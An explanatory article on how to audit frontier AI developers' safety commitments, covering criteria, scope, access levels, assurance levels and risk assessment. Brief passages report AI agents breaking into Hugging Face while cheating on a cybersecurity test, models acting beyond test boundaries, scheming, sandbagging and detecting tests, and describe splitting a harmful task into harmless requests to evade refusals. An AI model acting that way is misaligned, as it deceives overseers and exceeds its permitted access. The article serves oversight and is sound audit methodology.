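Suppose one developer promises to test every release and misses three in a year, while another promises to test "where appropriate" and tests almost nothing. An audit of whether each company kept its promises would report three deviations at the first and possibly none at the second. In Illinois, promising less may also be legally safer, because a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework.

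A developer can also weaken its framework during the year. The auditor should apply each version to the period when it was in force and tell readers about important changes between versions. Otherwise, the developer could miss a commitment in March, delete it in June and have the auditor judge the whole year against the June text.

The best remedy is to report on adequacy and adherence separately. The European Commission's Code already requires signatories to make this distinction when they assess their own frameworks, normally at least once every 12 months. For adequacy, they consider whether their processes suit the risks from their models now and over the next 12 months. For adherence, they look for cases where they did not follow the framework and explain why. An outside auditor could divide the work the same way.

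An auditor needs separate criteria for judging whether a threshold is adequate, because it cannot reject one just for seeming too high. The auditor could ask three questions drawn from the Code: whether the company can measure the threshold, whether it has justified it in writing, and whether it has left a margin for tests that underestimate the model. These questions would expose careless reasoning, but a company could still argue carefully for a threshold that later proves wrong, so an auditor will often be unable to certify that a threshold is safe.

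The auditor can also add criteria. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to define their own, and should judge a developer's practices against regulations and industry best practice as well as its own policies. If a developer's framework doesn't cover outside testing, for example, the auditor could add the Code's requirement. The developer never promised to meet that requirement, so the report should describe any failure as a gap in the developer's practices and not as a broken commitment.

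Taking these extra criteria from a published source is better than inventing them, because an auditor's preferences are not neutral either. Brundage and colleagues also want to protect criteria against gaming, which seems to conflict with the rule that readers must have access to the criteria. The auditor can meet both requirements by publishing the dangerous capability and the threshold while keeping the test questions secret.

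### When two auditors could disagree

NetChoice's complaint about vague terms is strongest for words like "meaningful". The Illinois definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose an AI agent works through the night and an engineer skims a summary of its actions in the morning. One auditor might accept that as meaningful oversight, while another might insist on a person who could have stopped the agent before it did damage. The interpretation affects whether the developer's framework has to cover that situation.

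ICAEW suggests that a law is probably too vague to use as criteria by itself if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both comply with it. Managers should then write down how they applied the law to their company and why, and the auditor's opinion should refer to both the law and this explanation. For oversight, managers might require a person who sees the agent's actions as they happen and has the authority, time and technical means to stop them. An auditor could check each of these requirements against staff rotas, permissions and logs.

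The parties should record the interpretation before testing starts, because afterwards they will know which interpretation gives a better result. The auditor should reject any interpretation that would surprise an ordinary reader of the original text, and include the final wording in the report. Even a sensible interpretation does not bind the attorney general, who may read the statute differently.

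A promise not to release models with "unreasonable" risk is harder to audit because the term is not testable as written. The company could define unreasonable risk as anything above its third risk tier, and the auditor could test whether a model stayed below that tier. That test would support a conclusion only about the tier, so the report should not state that the risk was reasonable. If the company will not offer a testable interpretation, the auditor should decline to conclude on that promise and list it as excluded. The auditor can still report on the other commitments if enough of them are testable to make the audit useful.

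### Rewriting a release commitment

A fairly clear commitment can still need a lot of work before an auditor can test it. For example, a hypothetical developer commits in its published framework not to release a new or materially changed model until it has run dangerous-capability tests on the release version and a safety officer has signed off. Before testing this commitment, the auditor agrees on the following definitions with the developer.

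| Term | Testable definition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Materially changed | Since the last tested release, the company has changed the weights, added a tool, raised the limit on computing per answer or changed a safeguard | Change history, compared with the settings on the live servers |
| Released | Anyone outside the development team can use the model, including other employees | Access permissions and server logs |
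| Release version | The exact weights, standing instructions, tools and safeguards that go live | Matching digital fingerprints in the test and release records |
| Run | Every test on a dated list finished before release, with the planned number of attempts | The list and the original test output, with times |
| Signed off | A named safety officer approved that version in writing after receiving the full results and before release | Approval record, and a record of when the officer received the results |

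The definition of "materially changed" lists types of change because nobody can be sure before testing whether a change made the model more dangerous. The EU Code similarly gives further training, additional tools and more computation during use as examples of how a model's capabilities can change materially.

A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. Matching fingerprints show that the company tested the version it released. But testing only that version could be misleading, because its safeguards may make it refuse dangerous questions and appear less capable than it is. The criteria should therefore require capability tests on the release weights and tools with the safeguards off, and then a separate test of the safeguards as released.

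The auditor should not count a test as "run" if it crashed or if a software fault made the model fail. The definition does not require the model to pass, because the published commitment doesn't. The company could therefore get an alarming result, obtain the officer's signature and release the model without deviating from the commitment. The auditor should raise this weakness when reporting on adequacy.

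The commitment also leaves open who the safety officer is. Under one arrangement that the Code accepts, the executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research or product development. If the invented company gives the job to its head of product, the auditor could add this separation of roles as a criterion and report the conflict as a gap.

In this invented example, the company made 240 releases in the year under these definitions: 12 new models, 48 existing models with changed weights, 130 with new tools or more compute, and 50 with changed safeguards. Other definitions would give very different totals.

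| Which releases count | Total |
|---|---|
| New models only | 12 |
| New models and changes to weights | 60 |
| The agreed definitions | 240 |
| The agreed definitions, but only for releases to outside users | 210 |
| The agreed definitions, leaving out models similarly safe to a tested one | 150 |
| The agreed definitions, plus every edit to a model's standing instructions | 600 |

The total of 210 is based on the Illinois Act's definition of "deploy", which covers only models made available to third parties and so would exclude 30 internal releases. The total of 150 is based on the Code's idea of a similarly safe model, and would exclude 90 releases that score no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks and have no known differences likely to increase the risk.

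If the company skipped tests mainly when it added tools, an auditor who counted only new models and changes to weights would examine 60 releases and might find nothing wrong. The other 180 would be outside the audit, so careful sampling would not find them. Counting all 600 could instead make the company appear to have broken its promise hundreds of times over small wording changes that it probably never meant the promise to cover.

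The auditor should also find out which definition employees used during the year. If managers told the release team to test only new models and changed weights, the company may have released the other 180 untested. The auditor should report this difference between the public promise and the internal instruction, even if the company now agrees to a broader definition.

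## Agreeing the scope, the access and the level of assurance

Once the parties have defined terms such as "release" and "signed off", they still have to agree on which models the auditor may examine, which employees will answer questions and who can publish the result. An accepted audit programme would settle much of this in advance. Brundage and colleagues found that, without one, developers and outside assessors usually negotiate a separate confidential contract for each engagement.

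### What the written scope must settle

The scope should begin with specific claims that could turn out to be false. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, agreed on such claims in November 2026, when it arranged to put six people inside OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

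The parties then need to identify the exact models and versions. METR's (2026) report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol lists access to the final version, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (its written reasoning). By contrast, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes testing a near-final version that was "representative of" GPT-5.3-Codex. That description may well be accurate, but an auditor relying on the test would need evidence that nothing important changed before release.

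To check some claims, auditors also need access to earlier versions of the model. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version are not enough to assess scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions, the tasks and rewards used in training, and the developer's response to warning signs. If the scope covers only the released model, the auditor should not draw conclusions about how the company trained it.

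The scope should state whether the audit covers models that only employees use, and which dates it covers. A test describes one version on one day, but a conclusion that managers approved every release must cover a period, such as a calendar year. The scope should also list what the audit excludes and why. Brundage and colleagues mention lack of resources, a risk that doesn't apply to the company, and denial of access as possible reasons. Denial of access would worry a reader much more than the other two. In Illinois, a developer cannot use the scope to drop duties that the statutory audit must cover.

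The auditor should choose interviewees from a full organisation chart, since the people who prepare a release may describe the approval process differently from those who wrote the policy. The auditor should interview them without a manager present. METR has proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

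Publication rights vary widely, even at one company. METR disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them in public without revealing the redacted text. SecureBio, which is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, still needs permission to publish.

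Apollo's terms with OpenAI fall in between. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. An auditor working under these terms needs access to enough records to check what employees say, because without them a serious tip may never reach the public.

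Finally, the parties need a way to change the scope if, for example, an auditor finds server logs for a model missing from the company's list. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be free to follow such leads, and that an independent mediator should quickly resolve disputes over access. If the company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference.

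Changes that narrow the scope need more care. ISAE 3000 forbids the auditor from accepting a change in the terms without reasonable justification, or from disregarding evidence obtained before the change. Bad results in the first tests are therefore not a proper reason for a developer to remove a model from the audit.

### Types of access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals or of how the company built it. With white-box access, the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights and its activations, which are the values it computes while processing an input. The auditor may also need a version of the model without safeguards.

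Access to a model reveals little about how the company makes decisions. For that, the auditor needs incident reports, internal risk assessments, meeting notes and decision logs. Records of the company's computing use can help show whether it trained or ran models it did not mention. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of OpenAI's new assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages might show what employees thought of a release before anyone wrote the official account.

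"Employee-level access" can mean less than it suggests, because employees differ in what they can see. At Anthropic, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of the company's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

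The parties can decide what access the auditor needs by asking which records could prove each claim false. For example, to disprove a claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, the auditor would need records of that use, and thousands of tests on the public version would not replace them. If the company will not provide such records, the parties should remove the claim from the scope and list it as an exclusion.

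Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because valuable secrets could easily get out through an auditor's laptop. Brundage and colleagues suggest monitored devices, work on company premises, and rules that let only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material. They also describe secure computing environments that would protect the company's model from the auditor and the auditor's test questions from the company. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software of this kind, but only on small systems that were not in production.

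### How a scope protects both sides, and how it can steer the auditor

A developer needs limits on cost, the use of its secrets and the tests themselves. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test. The written terms should therefore specify where a test may run, what the model can connect to and who will stop the test if something goes wrong. A written scope also protects the auditor from blame for systems it never agreed to examine, and gives the auditor something to point to if a manager becomes less helpful halfway through.

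But a developer that knows where its problems are can set a scope that excludes them without hiding any documents. It might offer the model with the fewest problems, start the audit period just after a bad quarter, or allow three weeks for a job that needs three months.

OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo, METR, and the research labs Transluce and Goodfire have drawn criticism of this kind. In many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team and can choose which employees they talk to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which could easily discourage someone who wants to report a problem quietly.

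METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader scope. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the main question in an audit like the one Illinois will require.

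This doesn't prove that OpenAI chose the terms to avoid trouble. The company responded, according to Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. METR can set its own priorities within the training run, and some restrictions protect trade secrets. But an assessor who sees only the permitted material often cannot tell whether a restriction protects secrets or hides a problem.

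Auditors may also accept such limits to keep a client happy. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR admitted that its need for strong working relationships with companies had affected its judgement calls, including a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. Auditors can insist on good terms more easily before the work starts, when they can still decline it.

The Frontier Model Forum accepts that developers may bring in outside assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". That is sensible when a company wants help with its own testing. In an audit, the company should not have the final say on timing and depth, because it could choose whatever is least likely to embarrass it.

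### Four ways a narrow scope can mislead

An auditor can be right about everything in the scope and still give readers the wrong impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four kinds. In each, the auditor treats one part of the company, or a simplified version of it, as enough to judge the whole.

Developers run many models, including research versions, previews for business partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor might find the main chatbot well controlled but never examine a riskier internal model. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. An audit of only OpenAI's public products would not have covered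 those agents.

A model with the same weights can behave differently if the company changes its standing instructions, filters, tools or memory. For example, an auditor might test a model in March with a strict filter on questions about viruses. In April the company relaxes the filter because it is blocking too many biology students. The March result is still accurate for the March settings, but customers no longer use them. The auditor should specify which changes would invalidate the conclusion.

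The auditor needs to test the assembled system in realistic conditions, because its risk can differ from that of the model alone. A model might refuse to write a complete program for breaking into a company's network, but an agent system could split the job into 20 harmless-looking requests, send them to separate copies of the model and combine the answers. Tests of single conversations would miss this. Conversely, strong controls around a model with dangerous capabilities may keep the overall risk low.

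Those tests are harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result. An auditor who widens the scope in this way should plan to repeat tests, or the extra coverage may produce mostly noise.

An audit of a developer's public service could be completely favourable and still miss the easiest way to misuse the model. The developer may protect that service with passwords, usage limits and abuse monitoring, yet store the model weights on poorly protected servers. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of those safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier developers have already had AI research stolen.

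### Auditing the whole company or part of it

Brundage and colleagues conclude from these errors that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis. The lead auditor would examine the models and systems, the computing hardware and the company's decision-making together. Hardware is included because unannounced large training runs or internal deployments may show up in the use of computing power.

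Outsiders do want that conclusion, but few audit teams could reach it today. To investigate a single incident, the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days on site at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

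METR's larger team at Anthropic faces the same problem. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, leaving some things unreviewed. That seems a fair warning about any claim to have covered the whole company, but it is a weaker objection to six people examining a few important claims in depth.

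A narrow audit is also better than a shallow audit of everything if readers can see how narrow it is. Brundage and colleagues allow individual audits to concentrate on particular areas, as long as audits across the field together cover the rest. But nobody coordinates that coverage now, so four assessors could each do good work at one developer and all leave out the same server room.

The best compromise for a first audit is to map the whole company and then test part of it. The auditor would ask for a list of all models in use, including internal ones, with each model's permissions, safeguards and users. They would then check the list against access records and, where possible, computing usage. After that, they could choose the riskiest areas for detailed work and name the others as exclusions. This would cost far less than testing everything and make portfolio blindness much less likely.

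### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence a frontier AI audit can support. At higher levels, the auditor covers more of the company and takes less on trust. They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length and rough cost | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
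| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that take sophisticated methods to reveal; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results; basic security failures | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud |
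| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs; material misrepresentations | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as collusion or tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware supplies |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

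At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system through black-box access to several versions, and can read its chain of thought and switch its safety filters on and off. The auditor runs private tests, does some red-teaming, reads documents the company provides and interviews a few key people, but does not check most of what the company says about itself. METR (2025) worked at this level in its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report.

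AAL-2 requires grey-box access, samples of training records, information about past incidents, and interviews with staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. The company also hands over its unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests to see whether staff ran them as described. The auditor also checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly in a test, and for differences between the tested model and the one in public use.

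At AAL-3, the auditor has white-box access to every model and can examine any system or decision. The audit lasts for years, and the auditor watches major training runs and releases as they happen. AAL-4 adds several independent audit teams, short-notice inspections, and physical tests of hardware for tampering, all meant to catch a rich and determined cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to arms control and suggest it could one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement.

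The team recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. For those companies, the main obstacle to AAL-2 is probably a shortage of skilled people and agreed methods rather than money. Even for the smallest developer under the Illinois audit duty, $1 million would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be achievable by early to mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. By early December, no published audit appeared to carry the AAL-2 label. That doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because an AAL-2 audit may have been feasible even if nobody had done one.

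Two current engagements come close to AAL-2 in some respects. METR's access at Anthropic looks deep enough for much of the work, but the reviews it published in October and November each covered one section of Anthropic's risk report. Apollo's four-month engagement at OpenAI is long enough, and Apollo will see training data and unreleased models. But its four claims all concern subversion by models, and AAL-2 also requires a broader look at the company's practices.

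AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not feasible when the team wrote. It suggested they might become feasible in early 2027 and late 2027 respectively, if significant investment began soon. A developer that advertises an AAL-3 audit in the next few months should expect hard questions about how the auditor reached that level.

### How the levels compare with limited and reasonable assurance

AAL-1 and the lower level of assurance in ISAE 3000 are both called "limited assurance", but they are not interchangeable. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. An AAL-1 auditor may accept the company's description of its own training process, but limited assurance on that description under ISAE 3000 would require more than accepting it.

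The higher levels don't correspond exactly either, because reasonable assurance can apply to a very small subject. After a few weeks with the right records, an auditor could give reasonable assurance that a developer published all its transparency reports on time. That would not make the work AAL-2, because the auditor would have learned almost nothing about the models or the rest of the company.

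An AAL-2 audit could fall short of reasonable assurance because the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. In a financial audit, which gives reasonable assurance, the auditor has to consider material fraud as well as error. An AAL-2 auditor who wanted to give reasonable assurance on a safety claim would probably have to do more to find out whether someone had altered or withheld records.

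In a legally required audit, the report can give an AAL beside the standard level of assurance to describe the depth and breadth of the work. Auditors can choose the AAL label themselves, so they should also list the access they had and the methods they used.

### A model scope statement

*Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, recommends disclosing six kinds of information: who the auditor is, the scope, the methods, the access, the safeguards on the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. The scope statement below, written for the invented developer and its release commitment, covers the items that the parties can settle before the audit starts.

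| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Claim | During the year, the developer released no new or materially changed model until staff had run the dangerous-capability tests on the release version and a safety officer had signed off |
| Criteria | The published commitment and the agreed definitions of its terms |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December |
| Systems | All 240 releases, including the 30 internal ones; the auditor will check the list against access permissions and server logs |
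| Exclusions | Whether the released models were safe, and whether the company protected their weights from theft; both need separate work that the budget does not cover |
| Access | Change history, live settings, original test output, approval records and server logs; release versions with safeguards off, so that the auditor can repeat selected tests |
| Interviews | The auditor chooses from the full organisation chart and meets people without managers present |
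| Changes | The auditor may add systems or records if the evidence points to them; the company replies within three working days, and a mediator chosen in advance settles disputes |
| Publication | The auditor publishes within 30 days of finishing; the company may correct facts and request redactions for customer data, legal privilege or security; the report marks each redaction and explains its effect |
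| Assurance | Reasonable assurance on this claim under ISAE 3000; no AAL for the company as a whole |

The exclusions prevent a favourable conclusion from turning into an advertisement that the models are safe.

A bad scope statement is often shorter than a good one and sounds more ambitious. It may promise an "independent audit of model safety" when the auditor will spend three weeks testing one public model. Vague terms like "appropriate access" and an empty list of exclusions are also warning signs, since no audit of a frontier developer covers everything.

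Other problems show up only when the auditor compares the scope with the company's history. The audit period might begin the week after a serious incident, or the list of models might leave out the one that caused it. The interview list might include managers but nobody who prepares releases. If the company can also block publication, readers may never learn of these limits. An auditor who cannot get such terms changed may still do useful testing, but should call it an evaluation, not an audit.

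## Assessing risk and documenting the risk factors

Once the parties have agreed the scope, the auditor has to decide what to examine most closely. In an audit of a retailer's accounts, the auditor can rely on an established programme for much of that decision. A frontier AI auditor can rely only on the risk assessment, which identifies where an important failure or false claim is most likely. The auditor documents the assessment to explain why some things were tested and others were not.

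In *A Proposed High-Level Approach to AI Audit*, Piazzi (2024) starts the audit with a list of all the company's AI models and a risk assessment to decide which ones to audit. If the auditor wrongly leaves out a model at this stage, nobody tests it, and the later steps are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

The IAASB suggests that the lead auditor, the team and any outside experts discuss where the subject is most open to serious error. The developer's risk assessment can also help, but it will concentrate on risks the company already knows about, so the team should draft its own list before reading it.

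### The audit risk model

Financial auditors often connect their risk assessment to the amount of testing with a formula called the audit risk model:

**audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk**

Audit risk here means the risk that the auditor reaches a wrongly favourable conclusion. It excludes the auditor's own business risks, such as a lawsuit or bad publicity. PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines the other three terms for financial statements, and the definitions carry over fairly easily to a developer's safety claims.

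Inherent risk is how susceptible a claim is to important error or fraud, before taking the company's controls into account. A claim to have tested every release has a higher inherent risk at a company with 240 releases a year than at one with three, because staff have more opportunities to miss one. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls will not prevent a failure or catch it in time. An auditor must test the controls before setting control risk below the maximum.

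Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's work will miss a failure. It is the only one of the three risks that the auditor directly influences. When the other two are high, the auditor has to lower detection risk with more or better tests.

In the invented case, the auditor wants an audit risk of 5% for the claim that the developer tested and signed off all 240 releases before release. The auditor sets inherent risk at 100% because no track record justifies a lower figure. The auditor then divides the target audit risk by the product of inherent risk and control risk to find the highest acceptable detection risk.

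| | No reliance on controls | Some reliance, after testing the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Target audit risk | 5% | 5% |
| Inherent risk | 100% | 100% |
| Control risk | 100% | 50% |
| Highest acceptable detection risk | 5% | 10% |

The second column needs a control other than the sign-off, because the sign-off is part of what the auditor is checking. The IAASB similarly warns that control risk may be less useful if the subject is itself a control. Suppose the invented developer's deployment software is meant to block any version without a test record and a signature, but engineers can override it. If the auditor tests the software and judges that it would stop about half of the improper releases, control risk is 50%. PCAOB's *AS 2315* applies the same reasoning to a control that catches serious errors about half the time. With control risk at 50%, the auditor can accept a 10% chance of missing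 a failure, which allows a smaller sample.

### What the formula cannot do for rare catastrophes

An audit risk of 5% means a 5% chance that the auditor wrongly accepts a claim, in this case that the tests and approvals took place. It is not the chance of a disaster, because the claim could be true even if the tests were poor and one of the 240 releases was dangerous. The formula also has no term for the size of the harm, so a missed test on a minor update counts the same as one on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

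Inherent risk is especially hard to estimate. An accounting firm that has audited hundreds of retailers has a reasonable idea of how often stock figures are wrong. Bone called AI a "novel risk", for which auditors may have no historical observations. This lack of data is still a serious problem when assessing catastrophic harm, because a developer with no catastrophes so far may be careful or just lucky.

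Setting inherent risk at 100% avoids the guess but creates a logical problem. Leslie (1984), in *An Analysis of the Audit Framework Focusing on Inherent Risk*, pointed out that 100%, read literally, means a material error certainly exists. An auditor who finds nothing must then have missed it. The 100% in the invented case is therefore a planning rule that the auditor will not reduce testing because of a low inherent risk.

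Leslie also showed that multiplying the risks can make a favourable result look safer than it is. The product is the chance that a failure exists and that both the company and the auditor miss it. Someone reading a favourable report needs the chance that a failure exists given that nobody found one, which is:

**(inherent × control × detection) ÷ [(inherent × control × detection) + (1 − inherent)]**

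In one of Leslie's examples, a material error is 75% likely, and the controls and audit procedures together have a 3% chance of missing it. Multiplying these gives 2.25%, but the risk that an error remains after a clean result is about 8.3%. The difference grows quickly as inherent risk rises. If the auditor of the invented developer thought a material failure was 90% likely and could not rely on the controls, clean results from tests with a 5% detection risk would still leave a 31% chance of a failure, so that auditor should plan much stronger tests.

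The company and the auditor can also miss the same failures. For example, a model that deliberately performs badly in dangerous-capability tests might fool them both. Suppose that out of 100 failures, the company's controls would miss 50 and the auditor's tests would miss 10. If those 10 are all among the 50, the auditor misses 20% of the failures that got past the controls. With inherent risk at 100%, audit risk is then 10%, twice the 5% target. Under the PCAOB's definition, the auditor should use the 20% figure, but would rarely know it. Using different methods from the company's own tests makes this overlap less likely.

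The formula can even imply that no testing of individual items is necessary. In the PCAOB's worked table, strong controls and other procedures sometimes bring the risk below 5% before any such testing. Skipping these tests may be acceptable when an error would do little harm, but an auditor examining safeguards against mass casualties should test some items directly, however good the controls look.

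### Earlier lists of risk factors

A risk factor is a recorded feature of the auditee or its systems that makes an important failure or false claim more likely. Several professional bodies and writers have published lists of risk factors that auditors can start from, although none of the lists was written for frontier developers.

Bone's six areas are:

- ethics and governance
- formal standards and procedures for AI projects
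- the management and privacy of data and models
- the way people and machines work together
- outside AI vendors
- cybersecurity and business continuity

The fourth is particularly relevant to AI agents. Bone gave the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of people relying too heavily on an automated system and underestimating the risk. Bone also argued that subjective risk assessments would be insufficient for AI, but this argument is hard to reconcile with the lack of historical data. Without data, an auditor has to use judgement, and the best remedy is to write down the reasons for each judgement.

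Most of the nine challenges ISACA listed in 2018 are problems for the auditor, such as a shortage of precedents, uncertain definitions, a lack of explicit guidance and a steep learning curve. These raise detection risk at every developer because they make the auditor more likely to miss something. Another challenge, outsourced AI work, varies between companies because some depend on suppliers much more than others. ISACA separately gives examples of strategy risks, and one of them, a governance structure that leaves nobody accountable, belongs in almost any AI audit.

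The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published a framework in the same year with three components, which were strategy, governance and the human factor. Under these it placed seven elements: cyber resilience, AI competencies, data quality, data architecture, performance measurement, ethics and the "black box", meaning the parts of a system that people cannot see into. The IIA said its procedures were examples and not a prescribed audit plan. One procedure is to interview the people responsible for AI results and verify that they can explain the underlying algorithms. This could reveal that a bank has bought a system nobody there understands. It would be less useful for comparing frontier developers, since none of them can fully explain how their models reach answers.

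Specialists in algorithm assurance, who examine automated decisions in fields such as lending and welfare, often start by scoring a system's complexity, autonomy and impact. Most frontier models would score high on all three, so the scores would do little to help an auditor choose between them. The specialists' next step, separating the circumstances that make a failure more likely from those that make its consequences worse, is more useful. For example, a rushed release makes a missed test more likely, and giving the model access to a laboratory's ordering system makes the consequences worse. An auditor who records the two kinds of circumstance separately can see whether the company needs to slow down its releases, restrict the model's access or both.

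### A list for a frontier developer

Brundage and colleagues propose that frontier AI audits cover four categories of risk. The right-hand column gives examples of specific facts an auditor could record under each.

| Category | What it covers | Possible risk factors |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | People using AI for cyberattacks, weapons, fraud or other crimes | A test score just below the danger threshold; a filter relaxed since the last test; a new tool that lets the model carry out steps it could previously only describe |
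| Unintended system behaviour | AI acting in ways its developers and users did not intend, including loss of human control | Agents that run overnight with wide permissions; signs that a model can tell when it is being tested |
| Information security | Theft of or tampering with models, research or user data | Copies of the weights in a customer's data centre; a long list of employees who can download them |
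| Emergent social phenomena | Harm from the way people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm | Long personal conversations; staff bonuses based on how much time users spend with the product |

To check the categories, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The categories covered every incident that involved frontier AI and caused very significant harm. This is good evidence that the list suits the harms already reported, but it can't show that the list covers a new kind of catastrophe. The team also deliberately left out broad social changes, such as people gradually losing skills because they rely on AI.

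An auditor working under a state law should then compare the list with the legal definition of catastrophic risk, which in Illinois covers only mass casualties or very large damage from a single incident. Misuse and loss of control could clearly cause harm on that scale. Theft of the weights might not hurt anyone by itself, but it belongs on the list because it could make such an incident possible.

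Emotional dependence and self-harm usually affect people one at a time, so they will rarely meet the single-incident test even if the total harm is large. Brundage and colleagues found that the California and New York laws do not cover this category, while the EU Code covers it in part. The auditor can leave it out of a purely statutory audit but should state the exclusion. Relying on the developer's own policies would leave other gaps, because they also found that company policies fully covered only information security.

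Some risk factors affect every category. Examples include a safety officer who reports to the head of product, test records kept in a spreadsheet that anyone can edit, frequent releases, and a recent loss of experienced testers.

The auditor should look for reasons to cheat as well as reasons for honest mistakes. The SEC warns in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* that auditors can concentrate on error and overlook fraud. The PCAOB cites a shortage of capital as one pressure that might lead managers to manipulate financial statements. At a frontier developer, the pressure might come from a launch date promised to investors. If the person under that pressure can also change the test records, the auditor should document the two facts together.

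Auditors should record these factors before allowing for the company's safeguards. Otherwise, an auditor might leave theft of the model's weights off the list because the company says its servers are secure, and then never test the servers. The international standard for financial audits also defines inherent risk factors as those present before safeguards are considered, according to the South African accountants' institute's *ISA 315 Revised 2019 Event Questions and answers*.

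### How large a gap matters

A safety audit has no sum of money to set the threshold for materiality, so it needs another test. Under the IAASB's test, an error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's intended readers. The auditor can assume that these readers know something about the subject and will study the report with reasonable care. Materiality is the same for limited and reasonable assurance because the readers need the same information.

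Counting deviations instead of money can give absurd results. The PCAOB says an auditor who relies heavily on a control might accept a deviation rate of 5% or less. In the invented case, 5% of 240 releases is 12, the number of new models the company released that year. The company could therefore have released all of them untested and stayed within the limit.

The auditor therefore needs to consider the kind of deviations as well as their number. The IAASB's list of qualitative factors includes the number of people affected, whether someone acted deliberately, whether the error affects compliance with the law, and how serious the consequences of non-compliance are. For the invented developer, the auditor could decide in advance that any new model released without its dangerous-capability tests is material by itself. A signature that arrived an hour late on a fully tested update would probably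 not be material.

The IAASB recommends planning for errors that are immaterial individually but may be material together. For example, ten late signatures by the safety officer over a year might be carelessness, but ten in the week of a major launch would suggest that the officer was approving decisions already made.

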